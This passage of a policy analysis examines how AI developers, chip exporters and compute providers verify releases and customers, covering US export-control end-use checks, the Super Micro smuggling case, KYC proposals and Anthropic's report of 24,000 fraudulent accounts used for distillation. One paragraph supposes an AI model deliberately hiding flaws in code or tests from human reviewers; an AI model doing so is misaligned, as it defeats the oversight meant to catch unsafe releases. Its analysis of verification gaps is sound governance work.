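Sharma's proposal focuses on the engineers who build AI, but their job is changing. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing says its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A licensing board would have to decide whether someone who tells Claude what to write is practising engineering. Even if it decided they were, a licence would show only that the person was competent to give instructions and review the results, not that they had reviewed any particular piece of code.

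An approach like the EU's or Britain's copes better with this, because the person who signs was never expected to do all the work. A senior official at a developer could reasonably certify that:

- the files going out are the same version that the testers examined, which a digital fingerprint can confirm;
- the company ran every test that its published safety policy requires, and the attached results include the failures;
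- the safeguards around the released model match those used in the tests;
- the record lists every departure from the policy and who approved it.

These statements describe past events, so an outsider could check them later. A statement such as "This model is safe" is harder to check, because AI models have no agreed equivalent of a medicine batch's registered specification, which says how much of each ingredient the batch should contain and how to measure it. The safety frameworks that New York and California require come closest, but each developer writes its own, so a signer would only be confirming that the company met standards it had chosen.

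AI-written code also makes the second statement harder to support, because the same model may have written the testing software. Human reviewers could examine a sample. If Claude made 10,000 changes before a release and reviewers found no serious flaw in 300 picked at random, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changes were seriously flawed. That still allows for nearly 100 seriously flawed changes, and one might be enough to disable a safeguard or spoil a test. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a flaw when they see it, which is doubtful if a model has hidden it deliberately. The signer could ask a different team to rebuild the most important tests independently, much as EU laboratories repeat the tests on imported medicines.

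A signature means little if the signer can't stop the release. Executives who sign a company's accounts run the company, but a professional who signs off on a model may not. They would need access to the test results, enough time to read them, and a rule that the model stays inside the company until they sign. The regulator would also need to hear promptly if the company replaced them. Otherwise a company that stood to lose billions from a delay could look for a more accommodating signer, or keep a junior one to take the blame.

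Large developers could easily afford such a signer, and New York already has a list that could include the signer's name. Foreign companies that sell access to a model in Europe could appoint a signer alongside their authorised representative. But someone who strips the safety training from a downloaded model would not appoint one, and open weights reach European users without an importer for the authorities to hold responsible.

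## How reliable are export-control checks on end users?

Anyone can download an open-weight model from another country, but the chips used to train large models must be physically shipped. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the restrictions. It tries to find out who receives the chips and how they use them, and sometimes sends an officer to check. Few company registrars check as thoroughly. However, the bureau visits only a tiny share of buyers, and a buyer who knows an officer is coming can stage what the officer sees.

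### From the buyer's promise to the officer's rating

An exporter of sensitive goods usually starts by asking the buyer for an end-use statement. The buyer states who will receive the goods, where they will be and what they are for, and promises not to pass them on without permission. For many licensed exports to China, the Chinese commerce ministry issues the statement. Dishonest buyers can easily sign one too, so its main value is as written evidence of a lie if investigators later examine the sale.

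The exporter also compares the buyer's name with government lists. The Entity List names foreign organisations that generally can't receive controlled American goods without a licence. The Unverified List names organisations whose legitimacy officials have been unable to confirm. Screening catches only companies the government already knows about, so a new shell company will pass.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the goods, the country and the buyer. If one is needed, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and may send somebody to visit the buyer first. This pre-licence check is meant to establish that the buyer is genuine, but it is rare. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, officials completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of which took place before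 shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for every such visit.

The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which deals with controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how these checks work. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an American embassy helps arrange a date. An officer then goes to the site, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings. A supervisor makes the final decision.

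| Rating | What the officer found | What staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer has the goods and uses them as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | Put the buyer on an internal Watch List and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer couldn't finish the check, for example because nobody could find the company | Put the buyer on the Watch List and consider it for the public Unverified List |

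Being listed as unverified can hurt an honest company. In February 2022 the bureau put two units of WuXi Biologics, a large Chinese drug manufacturer, on the Unverified List because officials had not managed to inspect them, which the company blamed on the pandemic. Its shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. Officials later inspected both units, and the bureau had taken them off the list by the end of the year.

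The favourable ratings are harder to assess, because supervisors often saw little of what the officers had collected. The inspector general's staff reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the bureau's case system. Specialists could produce more documents for most of these when asked. For seven checks they couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's report of the trip.

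### How many buyers get a visit?

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published a second audit in June 2026, on China and Hong Kong. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the number of exports and of approved post-shipment checks for each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks approved | Exports per check |
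|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The number of checks nearly quadrupled in 2023. In October 2022 the bureau had announced that it would start putting a buyer on the Unverified List if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, and could start moving the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days. That gave Chinese officials a reason to let inspectors in. But China also dropped its pandemic travel restrictions a few months later, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the threat caused.

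If the bureau had chosen exports to check at random in 2024, a buyer that received 1,000 shipments would have had about a 9% chance of at least one check (1 − (1 − 174/1,786,369)¹⁰⁰⁰). A buyer would have needed to receive about 7,100 shipments for the chance to reach 50%.

A buyer of AI chips has different odds of being checked, because the bureau doesn't choose exports at random. Most of the exports in the table are ordinary goods that there is little reason to inspect, and specialists are supposed to concentrate on sensitive items and suspicious buyers. If a shipment of AI servers were 100 times as likely as the average export to be checked, a buyer with 100 such shipments would have a 62% chance of at least one check. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, because the public version of the audit doesn't give a rate for AI chips. At the bureau's request, the inspector general also blacked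 out the kinds of goods involved in checks that never happened.

The table also leaves out much of the smuggling. If a smuggler sends a server to China through Thailand, the American export record may show Thailand as the destination. Checks on exports to China would then miss the server, so the bureau has to guess which buyers in third countries are fronts.

The bureau's staff have not chosen checks consistently. The inspector general found that most of the specialists who chose checks related to Russia did not know about the bureau's main targeting guidelines or did not use them. One looked for shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment, and they searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. A machine tool shipped five years ago might still be worth checking, but an AI chip shipped then has already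 done most of its useful work.

More checks would not necessarily mean better enforcement. The inspector general's office concluded that the bureau has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance. To do so, the bureau would have to compare buyers it chose because they looked risky with buyers it chose at random, and it doesn't appear to choose any at random. About 20% (132) of the 676 checks related to Russia in 2022 and 2023 ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating. Those buyers already looked suspicious, so the figure can't show how common diversion is among the rest.

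### Checks that nobody finished

The bureau approved the 642 checks in the China table, but they may not all have taken place. The inspector general's staff found 99 checks still open, some after several years, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. The 23 together covered goods worth $1.75 million, enough to buy only a handful of AI servers. Managers did not know about the open checks until the audit, partly because the case system can't flag overdue ones.

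Officers had carried out most of the other 76 checks, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, which they must do within ten days for a favourable result and five for an unfavourable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put a buyer with an unfavourable result on the Watch List, so a later licence application to supply that buyer would not have triggered extra scrutiny.

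Follow-up on the Russian checks was also slow. Of the 94 checks rated unverified, staff added the buyer to the Watch List promptly in 26 cases and at least two months late in 53, and had not added it in 15. An officer found that one company had no premises at the Hong Kong address where it was supposedly receiving goods, and recommended putting it on the Unverified List. Nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

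The bureau accepted both recommendations in the China audit. It objected to the finding that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. The bureau is right that it does other enforcement work, including criminal investigations and penalties of about $324 million in 2025. But a check that finds a missing buyer achieves almost nothing if the bureau records the result and doesn't act on it.

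Staffing is part of the problem. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that the bureau had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but had not done any bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016. GAO also found that the bureau had sometimes removed licence conditions it had agreed with other departments, without consulting them. The bureau said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Removing conditions limits what the visits can enforce, because an officer can hold a buyer only to the conditions in the licence. The Commerce Department agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, but said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond to them further.

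### Approving buyers in advance

The bureau can also vet a buyer thoroughly once, rather than for every shipment. Under the validated end-user programme, which began in 2007, the American government approves a particular foreign facility. Suppliers can then ship specified goods there without applying for a licence each time, and the company agrees to keep records and accept inspections.

In September 2025 the bureau revoked the authorisations of validated end users in China. The authorisations had let Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers bring American manufacturing equipment into their Chinese factories without individual licences. In its annual report the bureau calls this a loophole and says that licences now let it control the factories' capacity and level of technology. This objection applies even if nobody lied or diverted equipment. A government can decide that a buyer shouldn't have the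 goods even when it is satisfied about who the buyer is and how it behaves.

The data-centre version that the bureau introduced in 2024 comes closest to what an AI regulator would want. Applicants had to describe their customers, ownership, and physical and network security, whereas an ordinary end-use check focuses on the buyer of the hardware.

### The rule on affiliates

A company on the Entity List can try to get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. To stop this, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the affiliates rule in September 2025. The rule automatically applies the restrictions to any entity that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

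Suppose one listed company holds 30% of a Malaysian firm and another holds 25%. Their stakes total 55%, so the restrictions cover the Malaysian firm. If that firm holds half of a Thai company, the restrictions cover the Thai company too, even though the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 27.5%. If the second listed company cut its stake in the Malaysian firm to below 20%, the total would fall below 50% and the automatic rule would no longer cover either firm. The bureau said it chose the 50% standard to match long-standing Treasury practice on sanctions, which many exporters already follow (Federal Register, 2025).

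To apply the rule, an exporter has to know who owns its customer, and company registers and LEI records often don't show this. For example, the LEI system might not list either of the Malaysian firm's two shareholders as its parent.

The rule does handle missing records sensibly. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* explains that an exporter that can't determine the ownership has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before going ahead. An opaque buyer therefore faces delays, which give it a reason to disclose its owners voluntarily. Some honest buyers with complicated ownership would be delayed too.

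The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it, and was due to bring it back a year later. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary of a listed company can generally buy as long as it is not itself listed and the parent isn't using it as a front.

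### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The most serious test of end-use checks on AI hardware so far is a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

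Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reports allegations that Liaw and Chang found buyers in China and told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. According to the allegations, Super Micro assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to that company, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that half a billion dollars' worth went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. A specialist searching year-old records would have been far too late to catch these shipments.

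Super Micro's compliance staff wanted evidence that the servers were still where they were supposed to be. According to prosecutors, the group gave them forged documents and filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and stick them on the replicas. Prosecutors say the same replicas later fooled a Commerce Department inspection.

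Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Chang had not appeared in court by then. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

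Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces a charge against Shuwei "Sam" Shao for conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others, and alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and its customers. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes Shao as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. Sun's plea is good evidence that the diversion happened, but it doesn't settle what the other defendants knew or did.

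If prosecutors are right about the warehouse, the officials confirmed only that boxes with the right labels were in the right place. They could have learned more by opening some at random and switching the machines on. If one in ten servers is a dummy, an officer who tests 30 chosen at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If all the real servers had gone, one test would have been enough. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also contain a cryptographic key that is much harder to transfer than a sticker, so an officer with the right software could check that a chip was the one in the export record. A smuggler could still ship the servers onwards after the officer left, so the bureau would need to repeat the test without much warning.

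The officer might also have asked why a company that had spent $2.5 billion on servers was keeping them in boxes. AI servers lose value quickly, so a genuine data-centre operator wants them running. Power bills and network traffic can show whether servers are running, and they are harder to fake than a shelf of boxes.

In another case, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allege that the group bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never been involved in real estate, and received almost $4 million from China. According to the indictment, 400 chips got through between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped two later shipments. Because the front company was American, a seller could treat the purchase as a domestic sale, with no export licence needed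 and no foreign end user to check. Florida's company register would have correctly shown that the company existed, but asking why an estate agent wanted AI chips would have been a better check.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the requirement by the risk of diversion. Sales to companies with American parents are exempt as long as the exporter reports them. The rule gives officials a chance to examine a suspicious buyer before the chips leave, but they will need to make many more than 54 pre-licence visits a year to use it.

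### What the checks can reveal about AI

If an end-use check works, the government knows who holds a set of chips and where, and can estimate the most computation the holder could have used to train a model on them. A chip of the Nvidia H100 class can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run. A company with 1,000 of these chips would need almost eight years to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in New York's and California's definitions of a frontier model, while one with 30,000 would need a little over three months.

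A regulator could use export records to look for developers that should have registered but haven't. If a server with eight chips costs roughly $400,000, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would contain about 50,000 chips, enough to pass the threshold in about two months. The regulator could ask a company that claims to train only small models why it holds that much hardware. The records are much less useful against someone who modifies an open-weight model, because that takes only a few chips, which may be gaming cards that nobody has to declare.

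The quantity of hardware sets only an upper limit on how much computing an operator can do. The same 50,000 chips could be used for two months to answer customers' questions, train a weather model or train a model that helps to write malware, and the racks would look identical to a visiting officer. An ordinary post-shipment visit doesn't include access to the job logs or software that the officer would need to tell these uses apart.

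The holder may not know either, if it rents the chips out. Until recently, a Chinese developer could legally train a model on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre, and an officer who found every chip in its rack would have had no violation to report. The bureau's November 2026 rule begins to address this by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce it, officials will have to rely on what data-centre operators know about their customers.

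## Can providers of computing power and models verify their customers?

Banks have checked customers on the government's behalf for decades, and most proposals for checking AI customers copy their routine, known as know-your-customer (KYC). Someone who opens an account at an American bank gives a name, address, date of birth and identification number, which the bank compares with an identity document or a database. A company must also name its beneficial owners. The bank then rates the customer's risk, examines riskier customers more closely, watches for transactions that don't fit what the customer told it, and reports suspicious activity to FinCEN. These checks continue for as long as the customer keeps the account, whereas a company registrar may never look at an entry again.

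Few banks complied with American reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led other banks to report far more. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, people split larger sums between days and accounts, a practice known as structuring that is now a crime. Large banks still break the rules. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

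### Egan and Heim's scheme

When Egan and Heim made their proposal, American cloud providers did not have to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips. They proposed requiring checks on customers whose total computing use would pass a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have passed that threshold.

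Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect its proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors. It would also collect the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identification number of every beneficial owner, and check all this against government registers. The customer would outline what it needed the computing power for and name anyone it was subletting to. The provider would tell the government about "high-risk" customers, such as companies on the Entity List, those with unclear funding, or those that wanted far more computing power than the leading models had needed. It would keep records of both sales and refusals.

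A provider can't always know in advance how much computing power a customer will use. Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off anyone who reaches it without having been checked. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little or a huge amount, and customers spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team.

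Structuring is harder to deal with, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it with another provider. If it does 40% of the threshold amount with each of three providers, it passes the threshold by a fifth without setting off even the first warning. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, perhaps through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They warn that American antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors.

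They also hoped that the upcoming federal duty to report beneficial owners would expose shell companies. The Treasury has since exempted every American company from it. A cloud provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware LLC now has to rely largely on what the LLC tells it.

### What a provider can see

A provider of computing power can monitor its customers more closely than an export officer, who may visit a buyer once. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security by Heim and Egan (2023), points out that a provider can measure a customer's use continuously and cut off access, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

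In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make a fuller case for using providers in this way. They propose that providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules. After an accident, the records would also help investigators find out who was using which machines. Heim and colleagues think providers could do much of this with information they already hold for billing and maintenance.

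| What a regulator wants to know | Can the provider find out without reading the customer's code or data? |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Probably, with a rigorous check |
| How much computing the customer used | Yes, from the number and type of chips and the hours |
| Whether a large job is training a model or answering users | Probably, from how the chips are connected and used |
| What data went into the training | No |
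| Whether the customer ran a particular safety test | No |

If a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H100-class chips for 30 days, the provider can work out from the invoice that the chips could have done about 10²⁴ training operations. But that total includes failed experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A customer billed for 2 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore have trained a model below New York's threshold of 10²⁶, so the regulator would have to ask the customer whether the model reaches it.

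Confidential computing, in which chips process data in a protected form that the provider can't read, might change the last two rows of the table. Heim and colleagues hope customers could use it to prove specific facts about a job, such as which test they ran, without showing the provider anything else. For now, though, it mostly makes customers harder for providers to observe.

Providers also have commercial reasons not to check their customers too closely. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that train models in their own data centres, so that no company could avoid them by calling its use internal. But an outsider would still have to check what such a company reported about itself.

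### The American rule that stalled

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify foreign account holders, because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 also required providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models, defined at first as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

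The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The rule did not cover American customers, but providers would have had to ask every customer enough questions to tell who was foreign. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers who trained frontier models.

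Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. He kept his own 2021 order, so the department could still finish the rule's requirements on customer identity, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### A licence for "significant" computing

The government has since used export law to control rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling access to computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by a large majority in January 2026.

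BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

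According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The export regulations calculate a chip's TPP from its peak speed:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length in bits of the numbers used)

Nvidia's H200 performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 therefore takes roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes about 330 of them.

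That is small by the standards of frontier training, but a developer with enough time could train a capable model on slightly less. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H200 on 16-bit numbers. The same run would take about five months on 750 H200s, a quantity that would not require a licence.

To stop operators from splitting a large customer between buildings, the rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. It doesn't seem to do this for separate companies' unlinked data centres, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on all of them, but it could use them for three smaller models or to answer its customers'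 questions. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the bureau adds up computing power.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. If an overseas data centre starts selling significant computing power to one of these companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Operators that were already selling to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs to buy new chips every couple of years.

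A data-centre operator can't protect itself by not asking about its customers. Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) explains that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. Officials can also infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The operator must check its customers thoroughly, including for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries.

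BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote these restrictions, which BIS itself will enforce. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement before.

The rule has two gaps that customer verification would have to fill. It covers exports and later transfers abroad, so it doesn't appear to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The stalled 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify that kind of customer. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what an online shop displays. An operator can probably distinguish large-scale training from answering users' requests, but it can't easily tell whether 2,000 chips are training a shopping model or a chatbot without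 trusting the customer or inspecting the job.

### Finding the ultimate parent

A data-centre operator usually can't tell from a single register extract where a customer is based, which is the main question under the rule. A company's registered address may be far from where its managers work. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from mainland China. Their base is well known, but that of a small subsidiary with an unfamiliar name is not.

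Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips in Malaysia. The data-centre operator can buy an extract from Singapore's company register, which lists the shareholder as a company in the British Virgin Islands. That territory doesn't publish shareholders, so the operator has to ask the customer for an ownership chart and supporting papers. It can compare the people on the chart with those who negotiated the contract and those who paid the invoices, and refuse to rent if the answers are inconsistent. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, advises chip exporters to trace ultimate beneficial owners for the same reason, wherever the customer operates.

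Even a complete chart may not settle whether the licence requirement applies, because that depends on where a company has its headquarters, and companies can move. Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025. If a company like that has no parent in an embargoed country, it would seem to fall outside the requirement after a genuine move, whatever the nationality of its founders. An operator would then have to judge whether the move was genuine, which depends on where people really make the company's decisions.

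Chinese data centres that buy H200-class chips from the United States must also verify their remote users. Under a January 2026 policy, this is one of the conditions for BIS to consider applications to export the chips to China case by case (BIS, 2026). American officials will find it difficult to test how well Chinese buyers do this.

### Model weights leave the export list

The November rule also removed the export category for model weights, a model's trained parameters. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created the category in the last week of the Biden administration, only for certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, so the practical change is small. But licences to send weights abroad would have created an official record of which foreign companies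 held copies of the most capable American models, information that no other American register contains.

### How AI companies check their users

Most people who use a powerful model do so through an account with the company that runs it, rather than by renting chips or servers. For a long time, an email address and a payment card were enough to open an account.

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some customers to become a "verified organisation" before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface, which lets developers build on them. To verify an organisation, a person shows a government identity document from a supported country. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check gives OpenAI the name of a person connected with the account, but it does not show who owns the organisation or whether that person runs it.

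Both companies have also linked some capabilities to identity checks. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, because a request to find a flaw in software may come from the people defending it or from criminals. Users who verify their identity meet fewer refusals, and companies can apply for a whole team. Anthropic has a similar programme for security professionals, and in April 2026 it began asking some Claude users for photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. These programmes resemble a licence because they reserve risky work for named people, but nobody checks their competence. If one of them misuses the model, the company can close the account and identify the user to the police.

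Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a similar rule, the affiliates rule, later that month and then suspended it. Like exporters, Anthropic has difficulty finding out who owns its customers.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

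In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had got around its checks by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said their purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

The developers allegedly used services that resell access to American models. These services run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the copying among ordinary customers' requests. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a check on any single account would probably have found nothing odd.

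Anthropic says it caught the campaigns by comparing accounts. Many shared payment methods, sent similar requests at coordinated times, or used the same internet addresses, and some of the technical data matched the public profiles of staff at the developers. Only Anthropic has the full logs, and it has an interest in its account being believed because it competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls. Still, it gave figures for each developer and described how it traced them, which is more than companies usually disclose about fraud on their services.

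Anthropic said that fraudsters most often got in through accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and that it had tightened verification for all three. Companies like to offer these groups easier terms based on a university email address or a short application. These weak points are relevant to anyone who wants to rely on another organisation's attestation.

Requiring identity documents would have made the scheme more expensive but not impossible. If recruits charged $50 per account to lend their passports and faces, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, far less than the tens of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. The operators could save money by using fewer accounts more heavily, but heavy use makes an account easier to spot. Identity checks therefore work best together with monitoring, much as they do in a bank.

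### Who escapes, and who pays

All these checks depend on a provider that can close the customer's account, so they do not cover a company with its own data centre. Egan and Heim's scheme also left out providers with too few chips to reach its threshold. That made sense for frontier training, but modifying a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than any such threshold, and anyone with a payment card can rent them. Customer verification therefore covers the most capable models fairly well while their developers keep the weights private, but it hardly covers open-weight models.

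Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that if only the United States required providers to check their customers, those who valued privacy would move to countries with lighter rules. The November rule reduces that risk by applying to the chips even when they are abroad, as long as the best chips depend on American technology.

Checking customers' identities puts their privacy at risk even if the provider never reads their data, because a database of identity documents attracts thieves. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. Providers could reduce this risk by deleting each document and storing only the result of the check, but an investigator might later need to see the document.

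Verification also causes delays and refusals for honest customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expected their own scheme to cost far less because it would cover so few customers. The November rule has a much lower threshold. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H200s rent for about $1.4 million a month, which many ordinary AI start-ups could spend. The licence matters only for companies linked to embargoed countries, but an operator has to examine the others to confirm that they have no such links.

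Banks under similar pressure have closed the accounts of whole categories of customer, including charities that work in war zones, because the fees they earned didn't justify the risk of a penalty. A data-centre operator that could lose its supply of chips has the same incentive. It may well turn away a Singapore start-up because a Chinese fund owns a tenth of the company, even though the rule would allow the operator to serve it.

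## What does an audit report attest to?

An auditor with access to a company's records can find out whether it ran a particular safety test, but its cloud provider can't. Leading AI companies already give business customers audit reports and certificates. Most of these concern how the company protects customers' data, and few show how it trains or tests its models.

### How an attestation engagement works

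The engagement starts with a claim by the company's management, such as "we closed the accounts of departing employees within 24 hours throughout the year". The practitioner, usually a certified public accountant (CPA) in the United States, must judge the claim against criteria specific enough that two competent practitioners would reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A general claim that a model is safe can't yet be judged this way.

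Next, the practitioner gathers evidence. Answers from staff are the weakest kind, so they also inspect records, watch people carry out a procedure or repeat it independently. To check the claim about accounts, they might pick 25 of the employees who left and compare their leaving dates with the system's logs. If the company acted late in one departure out of 20, a sample of 25 would include no late cases about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵).

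With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion that the claim is correct in all important respects. With limited assurance, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong, so readers need to know how much checking they did.

### SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and model evaluations

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2, the report American businesses most often ask software suppliers for. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* calls it an "assertion-based examination", in which management describes a system and makes claims about its controls, and a CPA then examines those claims. A control is a safeguard or procedure, such as requiring two people to approve a software change. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity,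 confidentiality and privacy.

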